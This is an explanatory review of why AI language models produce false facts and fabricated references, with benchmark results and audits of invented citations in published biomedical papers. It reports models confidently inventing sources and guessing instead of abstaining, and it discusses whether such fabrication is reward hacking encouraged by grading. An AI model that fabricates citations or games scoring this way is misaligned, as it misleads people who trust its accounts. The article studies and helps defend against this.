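# The reliability of AI-generated facts and references, and the case for automated fact-checking

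## What can be wrong with an AI's facts and references, and why it happens

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to draft essays, legal briefs, medical summaries and literature reviews. Some of what the models write is false. A false or invented statement presented as fact is usually called a hallucination, and it tends to read as smoothly as the true sentences around it. References are the traditional safeguard against error because readers can look them up, but language models also invent references, garble them, and cite real works for claims that those works do not support. Automated fact-checking attempts to catch such errors with software that looks for evidence on a claim and labels the claim as supported, contradicted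 or lacking enough evidence.

### Five faults in one paragraph

Suppose a student asks a chatbot about coffee and sleep and gets the answer below. The answer and its sources are invented for illustration.

> Coffee, a plant native to Brazil, disturbs sleep for longer than most drinkers think. One cup six hours before bed shortens the average adult's sleep by an hour (Halvorsen & Pike, 2019, *Journal of Evening Physiology*). People over sixty are the most sensitive (Okoro, 2016, *Sleep and Ageing*). Switching to decaffeinated coffee restores normal sleep within three days (DeepRest Institute, 2022).

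Halvorsen and Pike never wrote such an article, and the journal does not exist. Okoro's article is real, but it came out in 2018 and has a second author. More seriously, Okoro tested only students in their twenties, so the article cannot show anything about people over sixty. DeepRest does promise normal sleep in three days on the cited page, but the company sells decaffeinated coffee and publishes no data. Finally, coffee is native to Africa, and the answer gives no source for saying otherwise.

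| Fault | In the example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Halvorsen & Pike | Search for the work in catalogues and publication databases |
| Real reference with wrong details | Okoro | Compare each field (authors, title, year, journal, identifier) with the database record |
| Unsupported citation | Okoro | Read the source and compare it with the sentence that cites it |
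| Untrustworthy source | DeepRest | Find out who publishes it, on what evidence and with what interest |
| False claim with no source | "native to Brazil" | Search for independent evidence on the claim itself |

A reference can pass one check and fail the next, as Okoro's does. Many fabricated references are chimeric, meaning they combine parts of real ones, so telling an invented work from a garbled one also requires a rule. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats a nonexistent paper and a real paper with corrupted details as distinct failures. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it now identifies a different one.

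### How a model writes a reference

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates references the same way, from the surname and comma to the year and title. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that the model predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

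A language model will probably name the right author for a famous paper. "Attention Is All You Need" appeared next to the name Vaswani so often in the training text that the model gives that surname nearly all the probability. For an obscure paper, the model spreads the probability over surnames common in the field, then over years that would fit, then over journals that publish such work. Each choice is plausible given the ones before it, so the result looks like a reference whether or not the work exists.

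A model often fills gaps of this kind differently on each run. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and, under identical instructions, sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The paper separates such arbitrary errors from those that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained a common misconception. Asking the same question twice can expose the arbitrary errors but not the consistent ones.

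AI models get some parts of a reference wrong more often than others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics without search and compared each field with the OpenAlex publication database. Every model got author names wrong most often. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the best of the nine, got the title right in 40% of cases when asked for fifteen references at a time, the authors in 13%, and every field at once in 8%. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply. These were open models of at most 32 billion parameters, far weaker than current commercial products, so the differences between fields and list positions are more informative than the percentages themselves. An audit of ten commercial models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), also suggests that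 author names are a weak point, because the fabricated references it found listed fewer authors than real ones. In the same audit, none of the 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for a formal citation contained one.

All this describes closed-book answers, which a model gives from its training alone. In a search-augmented model, software sends a query to a search engine or database and places the results in the text that the model continues. If the right surname is in those results, copying it becomes by far the most likely continuation. But the model still has to generate the copy, and *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still fabricate or corrupt bibliographic data while it processes the results. A deep research agent repeatedly searches, reads and takes notes, then writes a long report with citations. Fabricated references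 should become rarer, because the pages a search returns do exist. The risk shifts to whether each source supports the sentence that cites it, since that link can be lost over several rounds of notes and summaries, and to the quality of the sources the search finds.

### The argument of Kalai and colleagues

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why a model fills a gap in its knowledge instead of leaving it open. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI. The paper argues that hallucinations originate in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and persist because of how developers grade models afterwards.

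The mathematics compares writing an answer with a simpler task, telling right answers from wrong ones. Take a set of questions, each with at most V acceptable answers ("I don't know" counts as one) and at least E plausible wrong ones. Build a test in which half the items are valid answers from the training distribution and half are random wrong answers. Any model can sit this test: count an answer as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. If this rule misclassifies a share m of the items, the model's own rate of false answers, h, satisfies

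h ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to answers above the threshold and the share of real text that falls there.

The proof derives the factor of two in two steps, one for answers above the threshold and one for answers below it. The model gives each wrong answer above the threshold a probability of more than 1/E, but the test gives it a weight of at most 1/(2E), so each unit of misclassification there corresponds to at least two units of false output. Below the threshold, the misclassified answers are the valid ones that the model rated too low. A calibrated model puts as much total probability in this region as real text does, but at most V/E of it can go to valid answers, since there are at most V of them and each gets 1/E or less. The rest goes to wrong answers. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if δ were large,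 simply scaling the probabilities of all the high-rated answers up or down would improve the model's predictions.

Some facts follow no pattern, and for these m is bound to be high. Birthdays are the standard example. Assume that each question has a single correct answer, random and independent of all the others, with one way to write it, and that the training text contains no errors. Let s be the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

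h ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound uses the singleton rate because of an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many it missed altogether. A calibrated model must assign some probability to the missed facts, and for a birthday, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If s is 20% and there are a hundred million training examples, the two correction terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a floor of 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to this floor, so the bound is nearly tight.

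Errors in the training text would only raise the floor, so assuming clean data is harmless. The assumption of calibration matters much more. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates, and the floor doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated. The floor therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining but does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product.

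Kalai and colleagues concede that publications should rarely be singletons, because a paper turns up on its author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' bibliographies. The singleton bound therefore explains little about invented references. They suggest, but do not prove, that the cause is instead poor representation, because a neural network stores titles and authors less reliably than a database would.

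The second half of the argument is that benchmarks reward guessing. After pretraining, developers adjust a model to follow instructions and give good answers, and they compare versions on benchmarks. Most of these award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and an abstention earns 0. Guessing is better at any probability above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and abstaining is better. In general, with a penalty of L points, guessing is better only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. (The second penalty is misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint.) Of the ten prominent benchmarks examined in the preprint, nine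 gave no credit for "I don't know".

Deducting points for errors can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with one point off per error, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

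Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. In February 2026 they tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple remedy for hallucination: each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the remedy cut errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer watching the leaderboard would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the remedy raised all four scores. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without it, worse than a program that always abstains. The experiment shows that ordinary grading makes a useful remedy look bad. It did not vary the grading during training, so it cannot show how much of today's hallucination the grading has caused.

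### Objections and tests

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton bound by training small word-pair models on film facts and controlling how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Deliberately miscalibrating the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%. Both results fit the formula. The reviewers listed in the journal version are Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the original form of the bound in 2024, so independent replication would be welcome.

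Other work questions the assumptions behind the bound. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 version, an error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound no longer rules anything out, unless one adds a regularity assumption about the facts the model has not seen. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dispute that assumption for science. It treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, whereas a chemist can tell a promising compound from nonsense. They instead treat some unseen statements as plausible candidates, each true with a probability between α and β, and prove that a model then produces between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries per hallucination among those candidates. If each candidate has a one-half chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per hallucination.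 In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. Removing rare facts from the training text to reduce errors would therefore also reduce discoveries.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a more sweeping objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that the architecture is the cause and that incentives have only a superficial effect. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind current models, continues patterns of words without contact with the world those words describe, and so cannot detect that it lacks a fact. In their experiments, only an external module eliminated false answers, by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and forcing the model to abstain when the check failed. Such a module is a sound remedy wherever such a store exists. But their rebuttal goes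 too far, since Kalai and colleagues blame pretraining as well as grading, and OpenAI's public summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, attributes the persistence of hallucinations only "partly" to evaluation. Models also abstain without such a module, as GPT-5-mini did on 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that an abstention is just another learned string of words, so the dispute is over whether anything inside a model tracks what it has and has not learned.

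*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. The first is a proof that no computable model can be right on every possible input, though the proof does not establish how often a model must fail on the inputs people actually use. The second is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

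Naboulsi tested whether rewards cause fabricated references in particular, using preregistered experiments. The 900 questions, from law, science and medicine, asked for well-known works, obscure but real works, or works that do not exist. Twelve versions of open models answered them, some fresh from pretraining and others at successive stages of later training. On obscure works, fabrication rose from 4.8% before the later training to 56.7% at its end. Naboulsi had predicted a faster rise on obscure works than on well-known ones, since an incentive to look well sourced should matter most where correct references are hard to give. The results did not show this, even after three more models were added. Most of the rise came in the first stage of later training, when models imitate example answers, which is difficult to explain by preference rewards alone.

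The wording of the request had a clearer effect. Telling the later-stage models that citations were expected raised fabrication from 34% to 74%, while asking only for a longer answer raised it to about 45%. These increases could also come from the models simply following the instruction, and Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven". The study included no closed commercial models. Still, the practical lesson for users is that demanding sources from a model that cannot search can itself cause it to fabricate them.

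### What researchers have found inside models

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, offers direct evidence on whether models detect gaps in their own knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced these computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models. They found a circuit that makes the model refuse to answer by default. When a question concerns a familiar person or thing, features (patterns of activity that respond to a particular concept) suppress the refusal, and the model answers. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this goes wrong when the model recognises a name but lacks the specific fact, because the refusal is suppressed and the model confidently states something false. *Entity recognition feature steering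 in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues found matching features in a small Google model and confirmed their role by manipulating them, though only in English.

So a signal does exist, contrary to what Ackermann and Emanuilov assert, but it depends on how familiar the name is, not on whether the model has learned the fact. References seem especially prone to this error because a researcher's name may appear often in the training text while a particular paper of theirs may hardly appear at all.

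Chen and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct whether a given field of a reference was wrong. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on any other field, so a probe trained to detect wrong authors is little help in detecting wrong years.

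They then searched about 1.77 million neuron positions for the few whose activity was associated with errors, and kept between 30 and 224 for each field of a reference. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut title accuracy from 76% to 5%. Switching them off raised it to 83%, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%, whereas switching off random neurons made every field worse. For year, venue and identifier, switching off the selected neurons brought no real gain. Each condition covered only about a hundred references, so a gain of six points is about six references. The drop caused by amplification is good evidence that the title neurons affect accuracy, but the evidence that switching neurons off reduces errors is thin and comes from one model and one discipline.

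### Four measures of a checker

Users of a commercial chatbot cannot read its neurons, so most checkers work from the finished text. A checker makes mistakes of its own, and four numbers describe how far to rely on it. The base rate is the share of all items that are wrong before any checking. Recall is the share of the wrong items that the checker flags. The false-positive rate is the share of the correct items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are wrong. Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 references, of which 100 are wrong:

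| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong references | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct references | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. Recall is 90/100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 45/900, or 5%. Precision is 90/135, or 67%, so one flag in three is a false alarm.

Recall and the false-positive rate describe how the checker treats wrong and correct items respectively, but precision also depends on the base rate. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). If the same checker examines 1,000 references from a careful author, 20 of which are wrong, it flags 18 of the wrong ones and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Precision drops to 27%, so nearly three in four flagged references are correct.

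## How often current models get facts and references wrong

How often AI-written text gets facts wrong depends above all on what people ask. Without web search, OpenAI's GPT-5 in "thinking" mode got roughly 1% to 4% of its claims wrong on well-documented topics, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With search, the figure was about 1%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. But *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) recorded a failure rate of 65% for the same model without search. It used specialised questions, many of them about obscure material, and counted a claim as a failure if the cited source did not support it, even if the claim was true.

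### Answers from memory

The current version of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 questions from business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model is given each question once and responds in its own words, without tools. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention scores zero.

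The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which include partial answers and abstentions. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 61.6% and a hallucination rate of 49.8%. It did not answer 38.4% of the questions correctly, and 49.8% of 38.4% is 19.1%, so it gave wrong answers to about 19% of all questions, not half. Its net score is 61.6 − 19.1, or about 42.

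Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. It did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions to which it gave a wrong answer, is about 57% (51% to 63% allowing for rounding). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Different settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. The Gemini models therefore scored at most 64, which limits their accuracy to about 66%. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 65% for them, which is close to that limit.

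| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 616 | 191 | 193 | 49.8% | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 model, if 65% accurate | 650 | 14 | 336 | 4% | 64 |

The rankings differ because accuracy measures how often a model answers correctly, while the hallucination rate measures how often, on the remaining questions, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than the model in the worked example but gives far fewer wrong answers because it answers more questions correctly.

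Someone reading an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Excluding partial answers, the error rate is 120 in 910, or 13%, for Fable 5.2 and 14 in 664, or 2%, for the Gemini model. The Gemini rate would be higher if the model's accuracy were lower than the table assumes. At 30% accuracy, it would be between 8% and 9%.

On the table's figures, Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Above that ratio, the Gemini model is better. A low hallucination rate is not enough reason to choose a model, because a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

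Models have improved a great deal on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the benchmark came out, all but three models were wrong more often than right, and even the best had a net score only slightly above zero. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the progress. The improvement does not seem to come from models memorising the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the scores on the two sets differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

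### Answers with citations

Fan and colleagues tested how well models back up their claims with sources. They wrote 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and every prompt told the model under test to cite its sources. A checker then split the answers into atomic claims, retrieved the cited sources, including PDFs, and judged whether each reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. A claim had to pass both checks.

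One of their examples concerns SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which o4-mini often guessed. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper with the correct details. But the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught the error.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the checker looked in them for invented software packages and functions. An answer failed if it contained even one. The table shows the failure rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

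| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus 4.5 on programming, where the small increases are probably noise.

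For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured faulty references separately from lack of support for the claim. Search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's lacked support, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs and the models could not open the PDFs they found. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedia-type pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think likely explains the gap between them. If so, Opus 4.5 did better partly because it chose sources that are easier for models to read, and a scientist might well prefer the sources GPT-5.2 chose.

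In tasks that required citations, the models made more errors as conversations grew longer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, probably because the model builds on its own earlier text. In programming, errors became less frequent, since the follow-up questions tended to narrow the task. Extra reasoning had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest setting, while Opus 4.5 failed on about 45% at every setting.

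In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models were more likely to decline to answer when asked about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had made up than about real but little-known ones. This fits the finding that a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal, since an obscure paper, unlike an invented one, has left some trace in the training text.

These figures are approximate because the checker is itself a language model. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about references but only 88% of the time about support (the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on support). Today's models should fail less often than the table suggests, because the models tested date from late 2025 and newer models within a family did better. Without search or extended reasoning, the average failure rate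 was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

### Asking the same question again

All the tests so far grade one answer to each question, but a chatbot can be right one day and wrong the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

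The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive topics. Their typical mistakes were subtler, such as presenting old figures or policies as current, or giving rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

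Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate. But the kinds of error matter to anyone who plans to check AI text, because a quick search may well turn up a respectable page confirming a rule that is out of date or applies only elsewhere.

Google DeepMind measured consistency on a larger scale in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), using 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on the first attempt, but for only 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups did they answer all four versions correctly on every attempt. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2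 Astra had the top score, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time, so some drop is expected. This matters most to companies that ask a model the same kind of question thousands of times without anyone reading the answers.

The exam is much weaker evidence about false facts, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Its results also overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an opening prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts.

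### References on request

Chatbots became known for inventing references when people asked them for lists of sources and they couldn't look any up. In published tests from 2023 to 2025, the share of fabricated references ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%. The low figure comes from Deakin University in Australia, where researchers had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on psychiatric conditions. Of its 176 references, 35 were fabricated, 64 were real but had wrong details, and 77 were correct. Figures from this period often need to be checked against the underlying counts. For example, the headline of Mallett's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (2025) is true only if the real references with wrong details are counted as fabricated.

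When models had no search, Fan and colleagues found faulty references in 28% to 39% of claims, which suggests that the problem had not gone away by late 2025. Their count includes real works with wrong details, though, and half of the research papers they asked about had no more than 30 citations. With search, they found faulty references in 6% to 7% of claims, which is a better guide to a chatbot that looks things up.

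Specialised academic search tools do better still. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, took 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and ran them through an automated checker that compares references with publication databases. The checker matched 93, including 14 with small errors such as a wrong year, and flagged the other seven as suspicious. Tay looked these up by hand and found that all seven were real works, flagged because identifiers were missing or a title had changed between versions.

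So neither tool invented any references. With none in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and Tay describes the test as small and informal. But two 2024 studies that Tay cites, covering the similar tools Elicit and SciSpace, also found essentially no invented references. All seven flags in Tay's test were therefore false alarms, which is a small warning about checkers.

Ordinary software accounts for most of these tools' record. Tay describes a typical design, though the companies do not always publish theirs. The system searches a database and gives each paper it finds a label. The model cites papers in its answer only by label. A script then checks that each label belongs to a paper the search returned, and sends the draft back if one does not. The script replaces each label with the reference stored in the database, so the model never writes an author's name or a year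 and cannot make one up.

The script misses errors that are already in the database, as the 14 small errors show, and it would also miss a fake paper listed there. It doesn't check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, and Fan and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures were of this kind.

### Hard questions and ordinary use

None of these tests uses a representative sample of the questions people ask. Fan and colleagues looked for difficult material, and Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Hard questions are needed to tell models apart, but they produce higher failure rates than most users will encounter. OpenAI's charts probably understate the failure rate, because they cover topics that are well documented on the web. Full Fact's questions come closest to ordinary use, but there are only 22 of them. Users can still judge roughly whether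 a question is easy, like the capital of Peru, or hard, like the dosage advice in a little-known clinical guideline.

Developers' own figures need similar care. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% about three hours later, according to IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Fortune*. 新智元's *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026) adds that OpenAI restored the original number after people confronted it with screenshots. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and how the test is run. If that is right, a gap of two points between rival models means very little. The improvement on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 12.2% in the original announcement, is too large to dismiss in this way.

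Most of these rates are also per claim or per question, while people read whole documents. If a report makes 50 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 39% chance that the report contains at least one error, and the reader can't tell which sentence it is in. About 15 of the 50 claims would fail at the 30% rate that Opus 4.5 averaged with search on the hardest material.

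## Invented references in published papers, court filings and official reports

The tests described so far measured what models write. A paper's authors, reviewers and editors can all look up its references before publication, so a fabricated reference appears in a journal only if none of them caught it.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), describes an invented reference found by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, after Google Scholar notified him that a dental journal had cited his work. The reference's title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal, and its identifier did not lead to his preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had helped find references and that the team had checked them all, but that this one had slipped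 in during drafting.

Two large audits from May 2026 tried to measure how common invented references are. Their rates for biomedical papers appear to differ by a factor of 65.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. The papers contained 125.6 million references. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they kept only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed database gives each paper it lists.

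CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software then looked up each identifier and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. If the two disagreed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the work. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four contained it, while a real work with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error.

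The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.) One paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The widely reported twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, rather than the share of papers affected. That number grew from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Review articles, which doctors read for an overview of the evidence, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of 30 references were fabricated, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists.

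Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, without trying to prove any single reference false. The papers came from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth was a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. Software searched two publication databases for each reference's title and found 95.1% of them. It then discarded references to non-academic sources, such as news stories, and searched again with cleaner titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, it looked those up in Google Scholar.

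Some real titles never match because of garbled text or gaps in the databases. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the ordinary failure rate and everything above it as hallucinated. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. They estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued to December. Almost two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, the only collection they sampled rather than checked in full.

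### Why the two rates differ

Topaz found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million checked, or 0.004%, while Zhao found a rate of 0.27% in PubMed Central. Part of the gap arises because Topaz's average includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare, while Zhao's figure is for August 2025. For the end of 2025, Topaz found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Each paper had about 39 references that the team could check, so this is about 0.013% of references, which reduces the gap from a factor of 65 to about 20.

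Most of the remaining difference between the two audits probably arises because Topaz's team left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, where one would expect most fabricated references to be. PubMed doesn't assign identifiers to papers that don't exist, so a fabricated reference could enter the sample only if it carried another paper's identifier. Either a model had supplied that identifier or a publisher's software had attached the nearest match. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suspects the software, since few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers. If only 1.1% of the excluded references were fabricated, the two audits would agree.

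| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | Those with a PubMed identifier | All that looked academic |
| Counted as fabricated | Each work missing from four databases | Unmatched titles above the pre-2023 level |
| Why the count may be too low | Ignores references without an identifier | Accepts any title that several papers cite |
| Why it may be too high | About 9% of the flagged references are false alarms | Ordinary mismatches may have become more common |
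| Rate in PubMed Central | 0.004% overall, about 0.013% at the end of 2025 | 0.27% in August 2025 |

The false alarms matter little, since removing 9% would still leave about 3,700 fabricated references. But Practical Neurology notes that Topaz's validation estimated precision and not recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the software missed among the references it checked. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about its methods.

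Zhao's estimate depends on the assumption that, without language models, the unmatched share would have stayed at its pre-2023 level. Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would count as hallucination. For instance, authors might have begun citing more reports that the databases do not list. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in such mismatches would account for more than a third of the PubMed Central figure. A chatbot tidying a bibliography can also reword a real paper's title, which is an AI error but not an invented source.

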